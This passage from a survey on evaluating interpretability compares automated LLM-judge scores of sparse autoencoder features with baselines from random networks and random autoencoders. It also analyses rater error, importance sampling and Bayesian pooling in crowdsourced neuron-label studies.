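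Ratings of the kind that Rajamanoharan and colleagues collected wouldn't expose the error. A rater who wrote "coffee" would answer Yes when asked whether the feature is interpretable, and in a sense would be right, because the feature has a consistent pattern. The mistake is in the explanation, which nobody scored. A prediction test could catch it, but only if the new examples included words such as "coffin" or "coffer".

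The sentences really are about coffee, just as the Quora questions for neuron 221 were about songs, so apophenia doesn't explain this case. A control with random sentences would therefore not reveal that the label is wrong.

Ronge and colleagues also found accurate labels. A different coffee feature, in layer 18, activated on words for coffee in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly when the sentence was more closely related to the drink. When they amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Another label accurately described a grammatical pattern, "would have" and similar expressions, so automatic labels don't always favour topics. The researchers chose all of these examples by hand and give no estimate of how often labels fail. They argue that even a few easily found failures are concerning for safety-critical uses.

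## Dictionary features from untrained networks and random baselines

Since 2025, researchers have tested many thousands of dictionary features against the kinds of random controls that the human ratings lacked. The judge in these studies is usually a language model, so the results test the automated score that researchers now widely use in place of human raters and are not direct evidence about human perception.

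### How a language model scores a feature

A dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, too many for people to read. An automated interpretability score replaces the reader in five steps:

1. Run a large sample of text through the network and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a language model the passages that activate the feature most, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
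3. Collect new passages, some that activate the feature and some that don't, and shuffle them.
4. Give a language model the description and the unmarked passages, and ask which ones activate the feature.
5. Compare the answers with the real activations.

Researchers call this version "detection". In another version, "fuzzing", the new passages also have marked tokens, and the language model predicts whether the marks are in the right places. Both test prediction, like the two-image test for people, so an imagined theme shouldn't raise the score.

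The score a judge can get by guessing depends on the mix of passages. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages per feature, so guessing scores 0.5. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, used 14 passages, ten of them random. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" is right about 10 of the 14 and scores 0.71. A score of 0.75 would be well above guessing in the first set-up but barely above always answering "no" in the second.

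### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether the score can tell a trained network from an untrained one. They compared five versions of each of the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their layer weights and in their embeddings, the vectors a transformer starts from for each token.

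| Version | Weights of the layers | Embedding of a token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomized except embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Learned |
| Fully randomized | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Random, but the same at every occurrence |
| Before training | The model's original starting values | Random, but the same at every occurrence |
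| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector at every occurrence |

The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on 100 million tokens of text for each version and layer they examined. They drew 100 features from each autoencoder and had the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 describe and score them. The score is the probability that Llama ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

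In the largest model, the results for the trained network and all three randomized networks overlap, while the noise control is close to chance. The randomized versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits Bricken and colleagues' 2023 finding that the automated score clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Detection showed the same pattern as fuzzing, and so did using ten times as much training text in the two models where the researchers tried it. With 100 features per autoencoder, they could easily have missed a small advantage for the trained network, and they measured variation between repeated runs only for the smallest model.

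The features in the noise control have no pattern, but the language model still wrote descriptions for them, including one that lists function words and the occasional noun. This is the closest that these experiments come to apophenia. The descriptions didn't predict anything, so the scores stayed near chance. The high scores for randomized networks therefore can't come from a judge that finds themes in everything, and those features must have real patterns that training did not put there.

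### Why an untrained network has readable features

Many of the patterns are single words. One feature from layer 24 of a network with randomized layers activates on the token "tasks" in all three of its published top examples. The network doesn't need to learn anything to produce such a feature, because "tasks" enters with the same embedding every time and the residual stream carries that vector forward through the random layers. An autoencoder can then find a direction that represents the token, and anyone told to look for "tasks" can predict when the feature will be active. In the noise control, "tasks" has a different vector at every occurrence, so no such direction exists.

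Heap and colleagues suggest a more general reason. Text is sparse, in the sense that any passage contains only a few of all the words and concepts it could contain. Suppose that the vector for a piece of text is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ lists how strongly each concept is present (mostly zeros) and the columns of $D$ are the concepts' directions. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix $W$ produces

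$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The list $\mathbf{z}$ is unchanged, and only the directions change. For example, if three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.7, −0.7), and $W$ turns any point $(a, b)$ into $(2b,\, b - a)$, the directions become (0, −1), (2, 1) and (−1.4, 0). A passage that contains only the first concept, at strength 5, moves from (5, 0) to (0, −5). It still lies along a single concept's direction, so an autoencoder can describe it with one number, as before.

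This argument leaves out the nonlinear steps in real layers. When the researchers passed sparse artificial data through a small random network with a ReLU, the sparse structure survived and even looked sharper. However, inputs without sparse structure also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through the random network. Some of the apparent structure may therefore come from the architecture and some from the text, and the researchers leave open which matters more in a transformer.

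Karvonen and colleagues measured how much information about a text gets through random layers. They trained classifiers on the residual stream of Pythia-1B to recognize properties such as a person's profession or the language of a document. The classifiers were right 94 per cent of the time with the trained network and 84 per cent with the same network before training.

### Single words and abstract features

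Descriptions of features from untrained networks are often wrong in the way that the label "coffee" is wrong for a feature that also responds to "coffin". These three come from the examples that Heap and colleagues published for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

| Activating token | What the top examples are about | The language model's description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| "trainers" | Tennis coaches, training simulators, running shoes | People who train others, units of measurement, abbreviations |
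| "Stark" | Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, Tony Stark | People or entities with authority over something |
| "Pul" | The Pulitzer prize, machines that pulverize coal | Words with "Pul", often about the Pulitzer prize |

The networks respond to a string of letters, and the language model adds a meaning.

To measure how far a feature depends on particular tokens, the researchers calculated the entropy of its activations. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy in bits is

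$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of 2.

In the trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as expected if later features respond to ideas that many different words can express. In the randomized networks, entropy tended to be lower, and the features didn't become more complex with depth. The noise control had consistently high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. An abstract feature has to be active on many tokens and still be predictable from its description. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the researchers found such features only in the trained network. In the randomized versions, features that responded to more tokens were generally harder to predict from their descriptions.

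An average over all features can hide this difference completely, as these invented numbers show.

| Network | Single-token features | Features with many tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90% of features, scoring 0.90 | 10% of features, scoring 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Trained | 40% of features, scoring 0.90 | 60% of features, scoring 0.85 | 0.87 |

The networks score the same on average, but the trained one has six times as many features that respond to many tokens, and the descriptions of those features are far more accurate. Heap and colleagues likewise claim only that the usual averages don't show autoencoders finding more in trained networks, and leave open whether they do.

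### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the network trained and randomized the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder calculates how active each feature is for a given input, and the decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. The researchers built three baselines by restricting one part and training the rest as usual:

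- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random, and each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which text activates a feature are random, and only the activation threshold and the decoder can learn.

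The main experiments used autoencoders with 73,728 features each on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. One common type of autoencoder averaged 0.90 on the automated score when fully trained and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder. Both averages come from one run that scored 200 features per autoencoder. If the scores of individual features vary by about 0.1, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.02, so the two averages are practically tied.

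The results below are from three further tests of the same type of autoencoder, averaged over three runs. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. Sparse probing selects the one or five features that best separate texts with some property from texts without it, then tests how well they classify new texts. Causal editing replaces features of one word with those of another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating Paris with the French language.

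| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match trained autoencoders, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These two baseline scores come from different baselines, the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for causal editing. No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every test. Across all the models and layers they tried, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

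Some of the ties are also uninformative. In a later layer of Gemma, the trained autoencoder and all the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5. For probing, Karvonen and colleagues report that the residual stream's own coordinates, used without a dictionary, score 0.65 in the middle layer. If the two set-ups are comparable, the baselines did about as well as those coordinates, and the trained autoencoder did somewhat better.

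The near-tie on readability also has a simpler explanation than random directions that carry meaning. The automated score depends only on which text activates a feature. The encoder determines that, and it still learns freely with either kind of frozen decoder. The soft-frozen decoder isn't fully random either. The researchers calculate that the chance of a given meaningful direction lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, which rules out a close match. But a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of any direction at right angles to it, so its similarity to a meaningful direction could reach about 0.6. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 lowers that ceiling to about 0.3. The causal editing score then fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so the small learned part probably doesn't explain everything.

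The frozen encoder is the fairest test of readability because its random weights determine the text examples, much as random directions determined the images in 2013. Only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5, so the automated score does fall when a feature's activations are largely random. Even so, Korznikov and colleagues showed coherent examples from the best-scoring features of their baselines, including a feature for words that express kindness.

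They also used CLIP to compare pretrained autoencoders with random ones of the same design on images. In two layers some trained features showed clearer concepts, but in the other two many trained features were ambiguous. They report only their own impressions here, without independent ratings.

A separate experiment used artificial data, which the researchers made by mixing 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions and the fourth recovered 43 per cent, nearly always the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from features that mostly aren't the ones that produced them.

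### Tests that separate trained from untrained networks

Karvonen and colleagues also used several tests to compare autoencoders for Pythia-1B before and after the network was trained. The automated score, which they measured with detection, was only slightly higher for the trained network. They suggest that using detection may partly explain why their result differs from the fuzzing result, although Heap and colleagues also found similar scores with detection.

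The gap was much larger for probing and for a test based on the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier of professions. This test switches off the features most closely related to gender and measures how much of the possible improvement follows:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the classifier's accuracy on profession before and after the change, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If we assume $A_{\text{best}}$ is 95 per cent, the accuracies of 61.9 and 88.5 per cent in Marks and colleagues' experiment give a score of 26.6/33.1, or 0.80. To score well, an autoencoder needs features that represent gender separately from profession, and a feature for a single word is only part of what it needs.

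Autoencoders from the untrained network did better than those from the trained network on one test, which switches off the features for one category and checks that only the classifier for that category gets worse. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because classifiers on the untrained network start from a lower accuracy. That lower starting point also affects the other comparisons. Some of the trained network's advantage in probing was present before anyone trained an autoencoder, as the 94 and 84 per cent show. But the autoencoder added little on the untrained network, where its features did about as well as the raw residual stream values, or worse.

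*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a clearer separation for features read from raw coordinates without an autoencoder. Chance is 0.5 on its measure, and the researchers tried one random starting point per network.

| Network | Average score, untrained | Average score, trained | Untrained features scoring at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
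| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

The researchers also searched the untrained networks without target concepts and found one candidate feature, in Mistral. It responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", which have no evident connection. The untrained networks' scores are still above 0.5, which the researchers attribute to embedding similarities that persist through the random layers.

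### What a high score supports

A high automated score is good evidence that a description predicts which text will activate a feature, at least in text like the sample. It isn't evidence that training produced the feature, because features from untrained networks can score as high. Supporting that claim requires scores from an untrained copy of the same network, preferably for features with similar entropy. A high score also doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

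Within a trained network, the features that matter do tend to score higher. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They call a feature stable if a similar one appears in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5 per cent. Stable features scored higher on detection and were 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect score. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

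The word "substring" also appeared in 38.9 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features but only 11.3 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 and 32.0 per cent respectively. GPT-5 could tell from the description alone whether a feature was stable, with an accuracy of 0.88. A description like "words containing Pul" is therefore a reason for caution even when its score is high. The unstable features aren't pure noise, however, because together they span much the same part of the activation space in every run, even though they don't reappear individually.

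By October 2026, researchers had begun to check their own results against random dictionaries. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses dictionary features to detect supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. The change stood out from run-to-run noise by 15.9 standard deviations with the trained dictionary and by 16.4 with random directions in its place. The researchers concluded that the detection is not evidence about the trained features. Only the last step, naming the features that changed most, needs the trained dictionary, and the random control can't show whether those names are right.

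## Rater error and what it does to interpretability ratings

When people rather than language models check a description, researchers usually show them the inputs that most activate a unit and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call this perhaps the most common way to evaluate descriptions of neurons. The test covers only part of what a description claims, but extending it to other inputs makes it much more sensitive to raters' mistakes.

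### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that activates only on pets. Their dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A rater who sees only the three activating images will agree that both "pet" and "animal" describe all of them. Both labels get a perfect score, although the unit does not activate on the bear, the monkey or the flamingo.

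This score is recall, the share of activating images to which the label applies. Precision is the share of images with the label that activate the unit, and it can be high even when the label is too narrow. "Dog" has perfect precision here, even though the unit also responds to cats. The table adds six photographs without animals to the example, so "animal" no longer applies to every image.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union | Correlation |
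|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

Only the last two columns single out "pet". Intersection over union is the score that Bau and colleagues used in Network Dissection. The correlation compares the unit's activation $a_i$ on each of $n$ inputs with $c_i$, which is 1 if the label applies to the input and 0 if it doesn't:

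$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are averages, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if the activation and the label rise and fall together, and 0 if they are unrelated. It uses the activations themselves, so nobody has to choose a cut-off above which a unit counts as active.

A correlation over all inputs can also expose an imagined pattern. Suppose someone reads ten random sentences and decides that seven are about disappointment. The label has a recall of 0.7 on those ten. On new sentences, the unit will be no more active on those about disappointment than on others, so the correlation will be close to zero. This test requires new sentences, and Oikarinen and colleagues advise against testing a label on the data that produced it.

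One study checked 18 measures of how well a label describes a unit by starting with a correct label and altering it in two ways. One test deleted a random half of the places where the label applied, which made it too narrow. The other added about as many random false places as there were true ones, which made it too broad. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests. Recall never fell when the label became too broad, and precision fell for only 46 per cent of real units when it became too narrow. Correlation, intersection over union and three other measures passed.

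Most of the failures involved rare concepts. Suppose a unit activates on 50 of 50,000 images, and a label applies to those 50 and to 50 others. The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure, is the chance that a random activating image has a higher label value than a random non-activating one, with ties counting half. The 50 extra images lower the AUC only from 1 to 0.9995, because they are a small share of the 49,950 non-activating images, but they lower the correlation to 0.71. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the two-image test as close to AUC, which is another reason not to treat a high score on that test as support for a specific description.

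They also scored units whose meaning they already knew, such as those in a network's last layer, against correct and incorrect labels. Correlation was best at ranking the correct pairs first, averaging 0.88 out of 1, while recall averaged 0.67. Units in earlier layers often have no single correct label, so this result may not apply to them.

### A lizard in one image out of a thousand

To calculate the correlation, researchers need to know whether the label applies to each image, including tens of thousands that barely activate the unit. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that paying crowdworkers to check one label against 50,000 images would cost about 600 dollars, and that workers on Mechanical Turk answer wrongly about 23 per cent of the time.

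If 50 of the 50,000 images show a lizard and a rater is wrong 23 per cent of the time, whether or not an image shows one, the rater marks about 39 of the lizard images and about 11,489 of the others. About 1 mark in 300 is then right. The table shows what happens with more raters, or with more careful ones who are wrong 13 per cent of the time, assuming that raters make their mistakes independently. The last column is for a unit that activates equally on every lizard and on nothing else, so an error-free rater would give it a correlation of 1.

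| Raters | Error rate | Lizards marked | Other images marked | Marks that are right | Correlation with "lizard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 39 | 11,489 | 0.3% | 0.04 |
| Majority of three | 13.4% | 43 | 6,712 | 0.6% | 0.07 |
| Majority of nine | 3.5% | 48 | 1,747 | 2.7% | 0.16 |
| One careful rater | 13% | 44 | 6,494 | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Majority of three careful raters | 4.6% | 48 | 2,313 | 2.0% | 0.14 |

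Three careful raters together are wrong on fewer than 5 per cent of images, but because the concept is rare, 98 per cent of the images they mark as containing it do not. If the concept appeared in half of the images, a perfect unit would have a correlation of 0.54 with the marks of a single rater who is wrong 23 per cent of the time.

The same errors distort ratings much less when raters see only top-activating images. A typical rater shown ten images of lizards will mark seven or eight of them and correctly conclude that the label fits.

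The table is probably too pessimistic about easy images, since few people would mistake a teapot for a lizard, but errors are more likely on pictures of salamanders or snakes. The researchers tried a model in which the error rate varied between images and concepts, but it gave slightly worse estimates than a single rate. Some apparent errors may also be disagreements about what the image shows. Still, more careful raters would help. When three of the researchers labeled the same ten units as the crowdworkers, they agreed much more than the crowdworkers did, scoring 0.77 against 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

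### Choosing which images to show

A random sample of 180 images would contain no lizards 84 per cent of the time, making it impossible to calculate a correlation for the label. *Beyond Top Activations* uses importance sampling, which shows raters the most informative images more often and then corrects for the oversampling. An image is informative if both its activation and its label value are far from average. The label values are unknown before the study, so the researchers estimate them with SigLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text.

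If $p(x)$ is the probability of picking image $x$ in a uniform sample and $q(x)$ is the probability under the new scheme, each rating has the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. When the scheme picks a lizard half the time, each of the 50 lizards has a probability of 0.01 per draw instead of 0.00002, so its weight is 0.002. Every other image has a weight of about 2. A sample of 180 would contain about 90 lizards, so the estimated share of lizards is 90 × 0.002 / 180 = 0.001, which is correct.

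SigLIP may miss some lizards, so the researchers mix in uniform sampling:

$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

Every image keeps at least a fifth of its original chance of selection, so no weight can exceed 5. The method needed about one-thirteenth as many images as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. Most of that gain came from concepts that SigLIP recognizes well. For the 1,059 units whose concepts SigLIP detected almost perfectly, the average error of the estimated correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.09. For the 217 units whose concepts it could barely detect, the error stayed at about 0.27.

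### Pooling several raters

A majority vote treats two yeses out of three as a yes, however rare the concept is. The researchers instead calculate the probability that the concept is really present, using Bayes' rule. Let $C$ mean that the concept is present, and let $R$ be the raters' answers:

$$P(C \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(R \mid C)\,P(C) + P(R \mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)}$$

If $k$ of $m$ raters say yes and each is wrong with probability $\eta$, then $P(R \mid C)$ is $(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}$ and $P(R \mid \neg C)$ is $\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}$. The prior $P(C)$ is the probability of $C$ before anyone has rated the image. In one version it is 5 per cent for every image, and in another it comes from SigLIP. The results are for three raters with an error rate of 23 per cent. The SigLIP priors of 0.1 and 60 per cent are invented examples.

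| Raters who say yes | Majority vote | Prior 5% | Prior 0.1% | Prior 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | No | 0.1% | 0.003% | 4% |
| 1 of 3 | No | 1.5% | 0.03% | 31% |
| 2 of 3 | Yes | 15% | 0.3% | 83% |
| 3 of 3 | Yes | 66% | 3.6% | 98% |

With a 5 per cent prior, two yes votes raise the probability only to 15 per cent. This prevents much of the distortion that false marks cause for rare concepts. The formula assumes that raters err independently, so if three people all mistake a salamander for a lizard, pooling their votes makes the wrong answer look more certain.

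The last two columns show how much the image model can influence the result. Even when all three raters see a lizard, the probability that there is one stays below 4 per cent if the model's own estimate was close to zero. This is reasonable if the model is usually right, but it means the result is only partly a human judgement.

Pooling cut the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three, and the two techniques together cut the cost by a factor of about 40. The researchers collected ratings for 1,000 pairs of a unit and a label, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image, for $2,160. They estimate that uniform sampling and majority voting would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy. In an earlier poster, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the same group gave the reduction in cost as about 60-fold. The expected error for any one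 pair was still around 20 per cent, so the study is better suited to comparing averages than to judging single units.

SigLIP alone had only about 15 per cent more error than the human study. Human ratings pooled without SigLIP needed about 800 answers per pair to match SigLIP's error. However, the researchers tested this on image categories they considered relatively unambiguous, which are probably easy for SigLIP too.

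### Comparing the labelling methods

The study compared five automatic labeling methods on 100 random units from each of two image networks. The table shows the average correlation between a unit's activations and its label, with both kinds of prior.

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, 5% prior | ViT-B-16, 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
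| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| DnD | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, and the researchers think this is because it is the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole range of a unit's activations. DnD and MAIA use large language models to write descriptions, but did no better than the simpler methods. The researchers suggest that these two focus on the top-activating images, which makes their labels too specific. MAIA also sometimes returned labels such as "Undetermined Selectivity".

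The size of Linear Explanations' lead depends on the prior. The version in the study uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so a SigLIP prior could favour it. With the 5 per cent prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer significant in either network (p = 0.06 and 0.43), but it still beat the other three methods significantly in both.

Rater error could also have widened the gap between broad and specific labels, because correct specific labels usually name rarer concepts, and errors lower the correlation most for rare concepts. Pooling reduces this effect but may not remove it.

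Even the best method scored only about 0.2 on average, probably in part because some units are hard to describe. One ResNet-50 unit responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could describe it well. A few ViT units scored above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibex and mountain goats. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that scoring a label makes it hard to separate the quality of the label from the interpretability of the feature. Asking raters whether a unit has any pattern avoids this problem, but they may then report patterns that aren't there.

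### Correcting the share of units that raters call interpretable

Suppose a survey finds that raters call 70 per cent of a network's units interpretable. As in the comparison of neurons and features, this observed share is $o = th + (1-t)f$, where $t$ is the true share, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. Subtracting $f$ from both sides gives $o - f = t(h - f)$, so

$$t = \frac{o-f}{h-f}$$

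Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the raters recognize 95 per cent of real patterns. With the 33 per cent false-positive rate of a single annotator in the BERT study, the true share of units with a real pattern is (70 − 33)/(95 − 33), or about 60 per cent. Out of 100 units, raters would correctly accept about 57 and wrongly accept about 13, which gives the observed 70.

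With a false-positive rate of 14 per cent, the true share is about 69 per cent. In the BERT study, both annotators saw a pattern in random sentences 14 per cent of the time, so the other two numbers in the calculation must also count only cases where both annotators saw a pattern. If each annotator independently recognizes 95 per cent of real patterns, both will recognize a given real pattern about 90 per cent of the time, and the estimated true share rises to about 73 per cent.

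Researchers could measure the hit rate by planting sets of examples with a known pattern, but the measured rate would be too high if the planted patterns were obvious. Researchers who have not measured the hit rate can assume it is 100 per cent, which gives the lowest possible true share, $(o-f)/(1-f)$. For the imagined survey, with a false-positive rate of 33 per cent, this minimum is about 55 per cent.

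Estimating the false-positive rate also requires many controls. The 33 per cent figure comes from 58 answers, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 22 to 46 per cent, even if all the answers are independent. That uncertainty alone puts the true share between about 49 and 66 per cent. Narrowing the margin on the false-positive rate to 5 points either side would take about 340 independent answers.

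The correction is much less useful for rare things. In the lizard example, a rater marks 23.054 per cent of the images, and the formula correctly gives (23.054 − 23)/(77 − 23), or 0.1 per cent. But if the researcher believes the false-positive rate is 22 per cent instead of 23, the formula gives 1.9 per cent, which is 19 times too high.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that raters are as likely to see a false pattern in an uninterpretable unit as in a control. This may not hold, because the top examples of such a unit aren't a random sample. For example, they may include unusual sentences that rank near the top for many neurons. The display matters too, so a control for dictionary features should highlight as few words as a real feature does. The four studies of neurons and dictionary features had no such control, so the formula can't be used to correct their results.

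Raters must also apply the same threshold to controls and real units. The students in Rieth and colleagues' study reported faces and letters in noise far more often once the real targets were gone. Suppose raters see patterns in 33 per cent of the controls when these are shown in a separate batch, but would have seen them in only 10 per cent if the same controls had been mixed with real units. The correction would then lower the 70 per cent to 60, although the true share is about 71. The best protection is to mix the controls with the real units without telling the raters which are which.

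Even a perfect correction for rater error removes only the patterns that viewers invent. With a false-positive rate of 33 per cent and an assumed hit rate of 95 per cent, the correction changes the share of the BERT neurons counted as having a pattern from 84 to 82 per cent, and the share of random directions from 91 to 93 per cent.

To estimate how many units have a pattern that an arbitrary direction would lack, a researcher can use the rate for random directions as $f$, assuming that every other unit behaves like a random direction. If raters in the imagined survey called 60 per cent of random directions interpretable, the estimate would be (70 − 60)/(95 − 60), or about 29 per cent of units. For BERT the estimate is negative, because the neurons scored lower than the random directions. The study therefore provides no evidence that any of its neurons had a pattern that random directions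 lack, though it was too small to rule out a modest number.
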